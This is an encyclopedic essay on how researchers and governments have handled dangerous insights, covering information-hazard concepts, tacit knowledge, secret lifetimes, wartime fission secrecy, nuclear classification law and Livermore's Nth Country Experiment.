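# Security norms for research whose dangerous content is an insight

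## What it means for an insight to be the dangerous part

Researchers normally publish their findings and methods so that others can check the work and build on it, but some findings would also help someone do harm. Since 1939, when physicists began to argue over whether to withhold results on nuclear fission, scientists and governments have responded to such findings by leaving papers unpublished, classifying whole subjects by law, warning the makers of a faulty product before warning the public, and sharing sensitive results only with people they had vetted. Security norms are the rules and customs behind these choices, and they range from statutes to informal understandings among colleagues.

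The most elaborate security systems for dangerous research developed around nuclear weapons, where secrecy about designs works alongside physical control of uranium and plutonium. But someone who knows of a flaw in a lock or a cipher may need only ordinary tools to exploit it, and in that case the knowledge is the only thing to guard. Physicists, cryptographers, biologists and AI researchers have all had to ask how far rules made for nuclear weapons suit this kind of danger.

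### Information hazards

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the possibility of its spreading, where the information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". This definition is wide enough to cover both the genome of a lethal virus and the ending of a film. Bostrom catalogued such harms without trying to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so calling a finding an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it. He thought that in many cases the best response was to do nothing.

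A later post for the research group Convergence Analysis corrected two common misreadings. An information hazard is a risk, so a paper can be one even if it never causes harm, and the person harmed need not be the person who learned the fact. The post recommends the phrase "potential information hazard" when nobody can identify a specific way a finding might hurt anyone, and it advises against calling, say, all of biology an information hazard.

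Bostrom distinguished several forms in which dangerous information spreads, and three of them matter most for research. The first is the data hazard, where the danger lies in specific details, such as a blueprint or a genetic sequence. A harmless example is the luggage lock that airport inspectors can open with a master key, which has been sold to American travellers since 2003. The Intercept (2015) described how lockpickers found close-up photographs of the master keys in a *Washington Post* article, and then a more detailed guide on the website of Travel Sentry, the organisation that sets the standards for the locks. One security researcher turned the pictures into files for 3D printers, and several people showed that the plastic copies worked. Outsiders already knew that master keys existed, but they had lacked the shape of the teeth until the pictures were published.

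An idea hazard needs no such detail, because the general idea is enough for someone to act on. In September 2004, a cyclist named Chris Brennan wrote on an internet forum that a ballpoint pen would open his expensive Kryptonite bicycle lock. Kahney (2004), in *Twist a Pen, Open a Lock*, reported that Wired News cut four small slits in the end of a pen's barrel to ease it into a new lock, then opened the lock with a single twist, a method simple enough to describe in one sentence.

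The same episode illustrates an attention hazard, the risk from pointing people to something dangerous even if it is already public. Freedom to Tinker's *Bike Lock Fiasco* (2004), a post on a technology policy blog, observed that the trouble began when the trick spread, not when it was discovered. An update to the post linked to a 1992 message describing a similar technique, and a reader added that a British cycling magazine had printed the pen method that same year. Twelve years later, within days of Brennan's message, nearly 170,000 people had viewed it and 125,000 had downloaded a video of the trick from one site, according to The New York Times' *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Lock* (2004). In a quieter version of this, the photographs of the luggage keys were online for almost a year before anyone on a lockpicking forum remarked on them.

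Bostrom argues that a person who wants to do damage faces a vast number of possible methods, most of them poor, and that anyone who singles out the good ones does much of the searching for him. Clumsy suppression can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is worth having. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

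### Insight-limited and hardware-limited projects

How much secrecy can achieve depends on what a person who learned the finding would still lack. Someone who learned how to open the bicycle lock would need only a pen, so a leak would leave no real barrier. A project of this kind is insight-limited, meaning that its scarcest input is knowing what to do. In a hardware-limited project, the scarcest input is materials, equipment or computing power. The standard example is the atomic bomb. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a deliberately incomplete list of what a state needs besides the will to build one, including enriched uranium or plutonium, the plants to process it, money, specialists in several sciences and a place to test the device. Someone who had memorised a design would still lack nearly all of these, so a leaked design would leave most of the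 barrier in place.

Most projects require both an insight and equipment, and which is the greater obstacle can depend on who is attempting the project. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. He reported that a Canadian defence laboratory first operated one early in 1968 and that the design stayed classified for two years. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would have. Anybody who had built one before could put together the simplest version in a few days. Other laboratories had lacked a way to get an even electrical discharge through dense gas without an arc. The Canadians had solved this by using very short pulses and sending them across the laser's axis instead of along it. The project was therefore insight-limited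 for a physicist with a stocked laboratory, but an amateur with the same design would still have had to buy much of the equipment.

Even the atomic bomb is a mixed case, since both the material and the design were obstacles. According to an article in The Independent, the physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the fissile material to be the hard part and the design to be easy, but the design work ended up needing several thousand staff at Los Alamos.

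An insight can also reduce the amount of hardware that a project needs. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes an experiment in which physicists set a sapphire crystal vibrating in a vacuum chamber and time how slowly the vibration dies away. According to Collins, a group in Glasgow used to pump air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before every run. A visiting Russian experimenter halved the time and accepted a vacuum ten to a hundred times worse. He knew that trial runs at higher pressure would teach him most of what he needed, and he saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. The saving was modest, and the final measurement still required good equipment. But a rule that controls equipment and leaves ideas alone assumes a certain need for equipment, and a new idea can lower that need. Equipment can also reduce the need for knowledge,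 as when 3D printers made it possible for people who had never cut a key to make one.

### Tacit knowledge

Often a reader would still lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that documents do not convey. Collins defines it as knowledge that passes between scientists through personal contact and that nobody has put, or perhaps can put, into formulas, diagrams or instructions. He counts five kinds. The first consists of tricks of the trade that an experimenter keeps back or that a journal has no room for. The second arises when an expert and a newcomer attend to different variables, so the expert does not think to mention a detail and the newcomer does not know to ask. The third consists of things people can show only by pointing. The fourth consists of habits whose importance neither party has noticed. The fifth consists of things people do without knowing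 how, such as speaking their native language.

The sapphire experiment shows how large the effect can be. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had been reporting quality factors (the measure of how slowly the vibration fades) of up to 400 million. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had got much beyond 50 million. The Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow in 1998, hosted the Russian experimenter in their own laboratory for another week, and still kept failing for months. They passed 100 million in June 1999, during his second visit. Among other things, they had learned patience from him. They would have accepted a figure that stayed the same over a morning's runs, but he would go on for days, making tiny changes to the set-up.

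The ability to build a TEA laser had spread in much the same way. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins found that no scientist had built one from written sources alone, or by learning from a middleman who had not built one himself.

If a paper conveys only part of what a reader needs, publishing it gives away less than its contents suggest, so withholding it also protects less. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) took this idea to its limit in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, arguing that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. A later generation would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

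But tacit knowledge becomes less of a barrier over time. According to Collins, scientists come to understand why a habit matters and write it down, contact between laboratories spreads the rest, and eventually someone packages the experiment as ready-to-use equipment. Some findings hardly require tacit knowledge to begin with, as with the bicycle lock, which a bike-shop employee opened in five seconds.

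### Existence disclosure

A researcher may also announce a result but withhold the method. This is existence disclosure, and it can help others reproduce the result by showing them that it is possible. In July 1609 Galileo was in Venice when he heard of an instrument that made distant objects look near. A Flemish spectacle-maker had applied for a patent on it the previous October, and news of it had since spread across Europe. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Telescope*, Galileo hurried to Padua to see an example that a foreigner had brought there, found that the man had already left, worked out the principle, and returned to Venice with an eight-power telescope. In an account quoted in the Edward Worth Library's *Galileo and the Telescope*, he says that a letter confirming the report led him to look for a way to make such an instrument, and that he started from the theory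 of refraction.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter he wrote in the McCarthy years, that the one secret about the atomic bomb that might have been kept was that it could be built. He wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". The figure is rhetorical, but the mechanism is plausible, because difficult projects fail many times before they work, and a person who is unsure whether success is possible will give up sooner. A physicist told Collins that nobody who had tried to line up a helium-neon laser would believe it could work without having been told, but that "once you know it will go you can do it."

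Hearing that a result has been achieved helps a listener reproduce it only if they believe the news and are equipped to act on it. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian sapphire figures, and the claim alone did not enable them to reproduce the result. The Glasgow group came to trust the figures after a few days in Moscow, before they had seen a high value themselves, and that trust kept them working through the failures of the following winter. Galileo could act on news of the telescope because he could grind lenses.

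### How long a secret lasts

Withholding a result delays its spread until somebody leaks it or somebody else finds it. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how soon to expect independent rediscovery. Suppose that n groups are working in the area and that each has the same constant chance r per year of finding the result, independent of the others. The chance that at least one group finds it in a short period of t years is then about nrt, and the expected wait for the first rediscovery is about 1/(nr) years.

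If ten groups each have a 5% chance per year of finding the result, their combined rate is 0.5 a year and the expected wait is two years, compared with twenty for one group alone. If the discoverers then announce their success without saying how they did it, and the news raises the number of groups to 100, the rate rises to 5 a year and the wait falls to about ten weeks. If knowing that there is something to find also doubles each group's chance, the wait falls to about five weeks. All the figures here and in the table are illustrative. The table's last column gives the chance that no group has found the result after six months, a reasonable time to allow for fixing whatever the result threatens.

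| Groups searching | Yearly chance for each | Expected wait | Chance the secret lasts six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 years | 98% |
| 10 | 5% | 2 years | 78% |
| 100 | 5% | about 10 weeks | 8% |
| 100 | 10% | about 5 weeks | under 1% |

The actual wait can differ widely from the expected one. With ten groups at 5%, the secret has a 39% chance of being discovered within the first year and an 8% chance of lasting more than five. A single case is therefore weak evidence about the true rate. When the Canadians announced the TEA laser in 1970, many laboratories had been trying to raise the pressure of gas lasers, and none had got above about half an atmosphere. Even if rivals were finding such things at a rate of one every two years, a secret would still last two years 37% of the time.

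Real secrets depart from the model in several ways. They can leak, and adding a 10% yearly chance of a leak to the ten groups cuts the expected wait from two years to twenty months. Groups also differ in skill, so the sum of their separate chances replaces nr. One outstanding laboratory can count for more than all the rest, so the size of a field may be a poor guide to how safe its secrets are. The weakest assumption is probably that the groups' chances are independent. Researchers read the same journals and buy the same new instruments, and a clue that brings one group close to the answer tends to bring several close at once. Such clues also mean that the chance of discovery seldom stays constant, and a secret that has held for years may be closer to getting out than the formula implies. Wiener, who believed that every scientific secret gets out sooner or later, said that in this game a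 decade is a long time. But the sapphire technique took two decades to reach the West, even though its owners had published their results.

A delay helps only if defenders use it. Twelve years passed between the first publicity about the trick of opening Kryptonite's bicycle locks with a pen and the panic over it. In USA Today's *Kryptonite faces bike lock fiasco after easy hack revealed* (2004), the security expert Marc Weber Tobias said that the company already had pen-proof technology and should have put it in all its locks. Kryptonite did not say it would speed up the introduction of a pen-proof version until after the video spread, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times (2004). It is unclear whether the company had known of the trick all along. If it had not, the obscurity that kept the method from most thieves had also kept it from the only party able to fix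 the lock.

Secrecy can delay defenders more directly. During the Second World War, an equation that Wiener had helped solve came up in his own work and in at least two other military projects. Because the projects were isolated from one another, each had to discover the solution for itself. Wiener estimated that this wasted six months to a year, and probably much more. He doubted that an enemy who had stolen the result could easily have done as much damage with it.

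## 1939 to 1945: physicists withhold fission results

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus by striking it with neutrons. If each split, called fission, released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split other nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might be used to generate power or make a bomb. Testing whether fission released neutrons was cheap. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist with no job, borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon at Columbia University that March.

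The historian Spencer Weart points out in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that few laboratories could have done such an experiment, because it took ingenuity, a powerful radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions. But a laboratory that had the source had almost everything else it needed. For the people equipped to do it, nuclear research was still insight-limited, and Szilard tried to keep the insight secret.

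### Szilard and Joliot-Curie

Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists disliked secrecy and believed, correctly, that the chain reactions he then had in mind would not work.

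After the discovery of fission, Szilard tried again at Columbia to persuade physicists to withhold their results. Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

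On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a group in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing on fission. He promised to send a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed Szilard had given up, and in mid-March they announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

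The Columbia physicists had just sent the same finding to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to ask for a delay. Once he heard about the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard objected that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr agreed to it despite his doubts.

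Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributed this to a single letter that had already appeared in the *Physical Review*. Weart, who drew on the French team's recollections, found several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees loosely connected to Columbia. If others broke it, his group could lose both the credit and the money to develop nuclear power, which he thought was much closer than a bomb. He also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands. Meanwhile, a mistaken American press release had given the impression that the main result was already public. In his first cable he called the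 proposal very reasonable but too late, and in his second he said that he would publish.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). According to Weart, this report prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research began in both countries. The refusal therefore did real harm, and it rested partly on a mistake. The French and Fermi both believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, but only their two groups were doing this kind of experiment. A pact between them might have held for longer than either expected, although the discovery of fission was public and a third laboratory could have started similar experiments at any time.

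### Censorship by committee

When war broke out in September 1939, French, German and British scientists stopped publishing on fission. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II* quotes Lew Kowarski, one of Joliot-Curie's colleagues, as saying that until then the French and Fermi had practised "a kind of collaboration by publication". Papers kept appearing in the United States, which was still neutral. The government there had set up a uranium committee, but it seldom met. In April 1940 an admiral who attended as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

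Szilard had withheld his own work first. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a paper concluding that a reactor made of uranium and graphite had a strong chance of working, and asked the editor not to print it. He persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He also suggested paying young physicists extra for the papers they gave up, since they had not yet established their reputations.

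In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. He agreed to delay publication. But Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley reported the first step of the same process in a letter in the *Physical Review* of 15 June. They had not seen its connection with fission. Asking authors to withhold dangerous papers could not work in such a case, because the danger came from combining their result with someone else's.

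Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a committee of the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, then set up a review. Journal editors sent him papers on fission, and his subcommittee circulated them by post. It cleared the harmless ones for publication and shared the others with a limited number of researchers. Breit told authors that he expected to publish their work eventually, with its original date. Within weeks, sensitive American work on fission had stopped appearing, without any order from the government. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted letters on the discovery of plutonium the following winter, and the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to Inference (2021). *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes Fermi's later remark that secrecy "was started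 by physicists", not by generals.

Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because few people had to agree. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor, John Tate, and Breit could reach the leading researchers by letter. The researchers also now agreed on whom to keep the results from. German troops were pursuing a beaten French army, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. Withheld papers kept their original dates, which addressed one of Joliot-Curie's worries, the loss of credit. Breit also did not need a pact with Europe, because the war had already stopped publication there.

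### The graphite measurement

Historians have discussed the withheld result on graphite more than any other. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a light material that slows neutrons, so that they split uranium more readily, while absorbing very few of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare, heavier form of hydrogen. Physicists express the chance that a nucleus will absorb a neutron as an area, measured here in millibarns.

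In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption cross section at 3.0 millibarns, low enough to make a graphite reactor look promising. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but he withheld it after George Pegram, the head of the physics department, also asked him to.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reconstruct the German work on graphite from wartime reports. Werner Heisenberg had predicted that carbon would have a neutron absorption cross section of 3 millibarns, and Karl-Heinz Höcker had calculated that a chain reaction could tolerate at most 7.8. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen built a sphere of graphite bricks from Siemens and measured how far neutrons travelled through it. Their result implied 9.2 millibarns for the graphite as a whole. They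 burned some of the graphite and tested the ash for impurities, which accounted for only 1.7. They attributed the remaining 7.5, give or take 1, to the carbon. That range included Höcker's limit, and Bothe concluded that graphite would not work unless the uranium was enriched.

Much of the missing absorption came from boron, which ruins graphite at a few parts per million and partly escapes as gas when the graphite burns. Fermi had met the same puzzle less than two weeks earlier, when his own ash absorbed less than half of what he expected, and Szilard guessed that boron was escaping. In Germany, Wilhelm Hanle found about seven parts per million of boron in the Siemens graphite that April. But the German army, which ran the programme, distributed reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. Park and colleagues calculate that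 with this result, and a better value for how carbon scatters neutrons, Bothe could have reached 5.0 millibarns for carbon's neutron absorption, close to the 4.9 used by the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

The German army gave up on graphite in February 1942. Enriching uranium was too expensive, so its physicists concentrated on heavy water, most of which had to come from Norway. *Piles of piles* (2020) describes how Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly interrupted the supply. According to Physics Today's *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube*, the last German reactor experiment hung 664 uranium cubes in a tank of heavy water and failed to sustain a chain reaction.

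Some writers give secrecy much of the credit. Weart wrote that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Arvin Quist of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whom Mark and Scher also quote, thought it might have made the German effort significantly different. On this view, the American figure would have shown German physicists that Bothe's was wrong, and they would have gone back to graphite.

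Park and colleagues doubt that this would have helped the Germans. The German army's 1942 review acknowledged the boron in Bothe's sample but judged it "practically impossible to produce carbon with a higher degree of purity". Germany had received no American petroleum coke, the best raw material for pure graphite, since January 1940, and its steel industry was short of every kind of coke. The Americans solved the problem with an exceptionally pure coke from a Pennsylvania oil company, hotter furnaces and the highest wartime priority for supplies. By modern values, the Siemens graphite had a neutron absorption cross-section of about 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the best American product.

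The case for secrecy is therefore weaker than the older accounts suggest. A published figure of 3.0 would have reached German physicists before Bothe's experiment and might have led them to look for boron a year earlier. But they would still have needed large quantities of clean coke, and the army had other uses for it. Secrecy also kept the figure from friendly researchers in Britain, who regarded carbon as an unlikely choice and followed the French refugees who had joined them in working with heavy water.

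### Flerov's inference from silence

Breit's system kept results out of journals, but readers could still notice that American physicists had stopped publishing them. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. In 1942 he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to resume research. Scientific Russia's short biographical article *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* says that the army recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed that a Western project existed.

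The letter's effect is hard to judge because the spies' reports pointed the same way. But Flerov's inference was sound, and the missing papers were easy to notice in a field that had been publishing busily a few years before. Even TIME reported during the war that American science had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice for lack of new research that was not secret. Flerov knew enough to see what the gap meant. For someone like him, the silence was an attention hazard and a partial existence disclosure, since it suggested that the work was worth hiding, though not that it had succeeded.

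### From laboratory to factory

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* describes three main questions that American researchers still faced in June 1940: whether a chain reaction would run, whether anyone could separate the rare uranium-235 on a large scale, and whether they could get enough sufficiently pure material. The last two were largely industrial problems, and money could not be spared for them.

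Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history, *The New World* (1962), puts spending on the Manhattan Project to the end of 1945 at about $1.89 billion. About $1.19 billion went to Oak Ridge, whose plants mainly enriched uranium, about $390 million to Hanford, which made plutonium, and about $74 million to Los Alamos, where physicists designed the weapons. Producing fissile material accounted for more than four-fifths of the total, and design for about 4%. These shares understate the difficulty of the design, which occupied some of the best physicists alive.

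Germany never came near this scale. Physics Today's *A note on German uranium stores* reports that Heisenberg planned a large experiment with 3 tons of uranium metal, while a single Hanford reactor held 255 tons. By the middle of the war, hardware limited progress toward a bomb, and hiding equations from Germany mattered less than it had in 1939.

Learning design secrets could still reduce the hardware a rival needed. The Western Allies had tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore, and the poorer ore left to the Soviet Union made it slow and expensive to separate enough uranium-235. That ore was good enough to make plutonium, but plutonium does not work in the simplest bomb, which fires one piece of fissile material into another. It needs implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core from all sides. Two spies gave the Soviet Union the American implosion design, and Soviet scientists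 copied it for their first test in 1949. The leak helped them get around the shortage of high-grade ore, although they still had to build reactors to make the plutonium.

The spies also exposed a limit of the wartime arrangements. Physicists had agreed to keep their results from Germany, but most of the people who passed secrets to Moscow did so out of sympathy with the Soviet Union, which was then an ally.

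### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed that an atomic bomb could be built and that an aircraft could carry it. Wiener thought this was the only secret worth keeping. President Truman announced that day that the project had cost two billion dollars and employed 125,000 people at the peak of construction, so other governments also learned roughly how large an effort it took.

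When the United States announced the bombing of Hiroshima, Britain was holding ten German scientists at a country house called Farm Hall and secretly recording their conversations. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news, but eight days later he gave the others a mostly correct lecture on how such a bomb might work. After learning that the bomb existed, he had returned to a calculation he already knew enough physics to do. Soviet leaders already knew about the project from their spies, but now they knew it had succeeded. On 20 August they created a special committee to run a crash programme.

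The US government released the Smyth Report, by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, less than a week after Hiroshima. It described the physics, the methods of producing fissile material and the organisation of the project, but left out much about the design of the weapon. According to Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, officials released the report partly because they believed that citizens of a democracy should know about something so important, and partly because they expected the Soviet Union to obtain most of the information anyway.

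They also wanted a single official account to tell former employees what they were free to discuss. Breit's network had depended on a small number of physicists who knew one another, but tens of thousands of people had since worked on the bomb. With the war over, they were beginning to talk to journalists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, feared that uncontrolled disclosures would "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress". In his foreword, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

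The historian Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), found that Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a primer for thousands of newcomers joining their programme. Its omissions also gave them hints about which approaches might not work. Even a general account of which methods had succeeded could save effort for a country about to spend years building plants.

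Physicists still worked out material that the report left out. According to Physics Today (2012), William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars in the autumn of 1945 that started from the report and extended it where their own knowledge allowed. By early 1946 they had a book manuscript, *Nuclear Fission and Atomic Energy*. The wartime rules had asked scientists to wait until the fighting ended to publish, and the group now expected to do so. Congress was about to replace those rules with permanent ones in the Atomic Energy Act.

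## 1946 to 1979: nuclear secrecy becomes law, and is tested

In the spring of 1946 the US government was considering two different ways to control the bomb. In March the State Department published a plan under which an international authority would control the world's uranium and plutonium, and no country would have nuclear weapons. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on his blog Restricted Data, that this plan relied on physical control of materials and explicitly not on secrecy. Meanwhile Congress was debating a bill by Senator Brien McMahon to transfer control of atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission. In April, two months after news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, a Senate committee added what Wellerstein calls draconian secrecy rules to the bill. The international plan failed at the United Nations, and the secrecy rules became law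 that August as part of the Atomic Energy Act.

### The "born secret" rule

The Act created the legal category Restricted Data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissile material and using it to generate power. The only exception was data that the new Atomic Energy Commission had judged safe to publish. Wellerstein explains in *About the blog*, a page on his blog, also named Restricted Data, that Congress made the definition deliberately expansive. "All data" included data that the government had not created, and data that no official thought dangerous.

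Restricted Data, such as a calculation about bomb design, was secret from the moment it existed, whoever had produced it, and stayed secret until an official released it. An ordinary military secret, by contrast, has to be classified by an official. This became known as the "born secret" rule, although the phrase is not in the Act. As written, the rule applied even to a professor working alone from library books. Anyone who disclosed Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. D'Agostino (2021), introducing an interview with Wellerstein, explains that the bomb seemed such a singular threat to humanity that its secrets needed a special legal construction.

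In 1954 Congress rewrote the Act so that private companies could build reactors and the government could share more information with its allies, but it kept the born secret rule. According to Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the new Act also defined a second type of protected information, which officials came to call Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still secret. It mainly concerns the military use of weapons, such as their number and where the armed forces keep them.

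The Commission also took over the Manhattan Project's controls on access. To see weapons design data, a person needed a "Q" clearance, granted after a background investigation, and had to need the particular information for their work. General Groves had compartmentalized the wartime project this way so that few of its scientists could see the whole. The Commission later sorted weapons data into numbered categories, and a person cleared for one could not automatically read another. Even a committee of Congress had to record who read its copy of a secret 1969 Livermore report. That copy, one of about 109 numbered copies, has a cover sheet that each person who read any part had to initial and date.

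### What espionage gave the Soviet Union

By the time the Act passed, spies had sent the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall separately supplied the implosion design. Others provided plant designs for Oak Ridge and data on a Canadian reactor, and one handed over a tiny sample of uranium-235. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were spies. Wellerstein argues in *Restricted Data* (2021) that wartime security kept the project secret from Germany and the American public but failed against the Soviet Union. Groves told Congress after the war that his security staff had concentrated more on leaks and indiscretions than on disloyalty.

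The Soviet Union tested its copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway cites estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American design, so espionage saved perhaps two or three years. Soviet physicists had been studying chain reactions since 1939, and Holloway thinks they could use the intelligence only because they were already so advanced.

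Michael Gordin, whose *Red Cloud at Dawn* traced how Soviet engineers used the Smyth Report, doubts that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists could not be sure the documents were genuine and so checked everything repeatedly. He concedes that the documents "surely saved much uncertainty". He is right that a stolen design cannot simply be built, but checking an answer is usually quicker than finding one, and two independent spies had supplied the same answer. The spies probably saved a year or more, though nobody can calculate the exact figure.

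Even a short delay might have mattered. According to *Spies* (2009), by John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, in 1948 Stalin refused a North Korean request to back an invasion of the South because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the United States.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The Soviet case leaves open how much a country could do without spies. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, tested this in the Nth Country Experiment. It asked a few young physicists to act as the scientists of a country seeking the bomb and to design one from published sources alone. American analysts called the spread of nuclear weapons the "Nth country problem" because nobody knew how many countries would eventually have them. The National Security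 Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, has published what the government has released about the experiment.

David Dobson and David Pipkorn began working half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had earned their doctorates in 1964, in fields largely unrelated to bombs. According to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and all Selden knew about explosives was that TNT was one.

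The participants could read anything unclassified. If they wanted an experiment or a long calculation, they described it in writing, and laboratory staff wrote back with a result based only on techniques in the open literature. The staff volunteered nothing, and in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, compared them to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

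The laboratory insisted on written messages because an expert's raised eyebrows could have told the physicists whether they were on the right track. The physicists recorded anything they might have learned by accident. When a colleague started telling Dobson what had surprised him most about thermonuclear weapons, Dobson cut him off and left.

Under the born secret rule, the three physicists needed Q clearances even though they had to avoid classified information, because the law made their own deductions secret. The fact that they had succeeded using only open sources was unclassified, but almost any further detail was classified. Frank recalled someone suggesting that their briefing be labeled "Unclassified-Restricted Data".

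They had a first complete design by December 1965 and submitted the final one a year later. The work took two and a half years but only about three person-years of effort, almost half of which went into documentation. They chose the harder of the two wartime types of bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and thought they could have finished the simpler type much sooner. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, remarked that a government might care less about scientific appeal and more about quick results.

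In April 1967 the laboratory told the physicists to assume that their bomb had been tested, gave them the results and threw a small party, with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". Decades later, Dobson said Frank had told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. A State Department notice described the design as workable. But Eby and Germain thought the designers' confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted, and Livermore's computer programs, which the three had not been allowed to use, gave different values for some of the designers' numbers.

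The result is hard to assess more closely because the Energy Department has cut most of the technical content from the released reports. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, notes that the department withheld the whole bibliography, which listed only unclassified publications. It also removed the specific conclusions about whether the design was practical. When someone requested the physicists' full report, officials found it but said a declassification review would take a long time, according to correspondence in MuckRock's *UCRL-50239*.

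The experiment also left out much of what a real country would have to do. Under its rules, the physicists were to assume that any material could be made into any shape. The laboratory left aside the problem of obtaining plutonium, and nobody built the device. The support staff tried not to help, but they were experienced weapons scientists who knew how to answer a well-posed question. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

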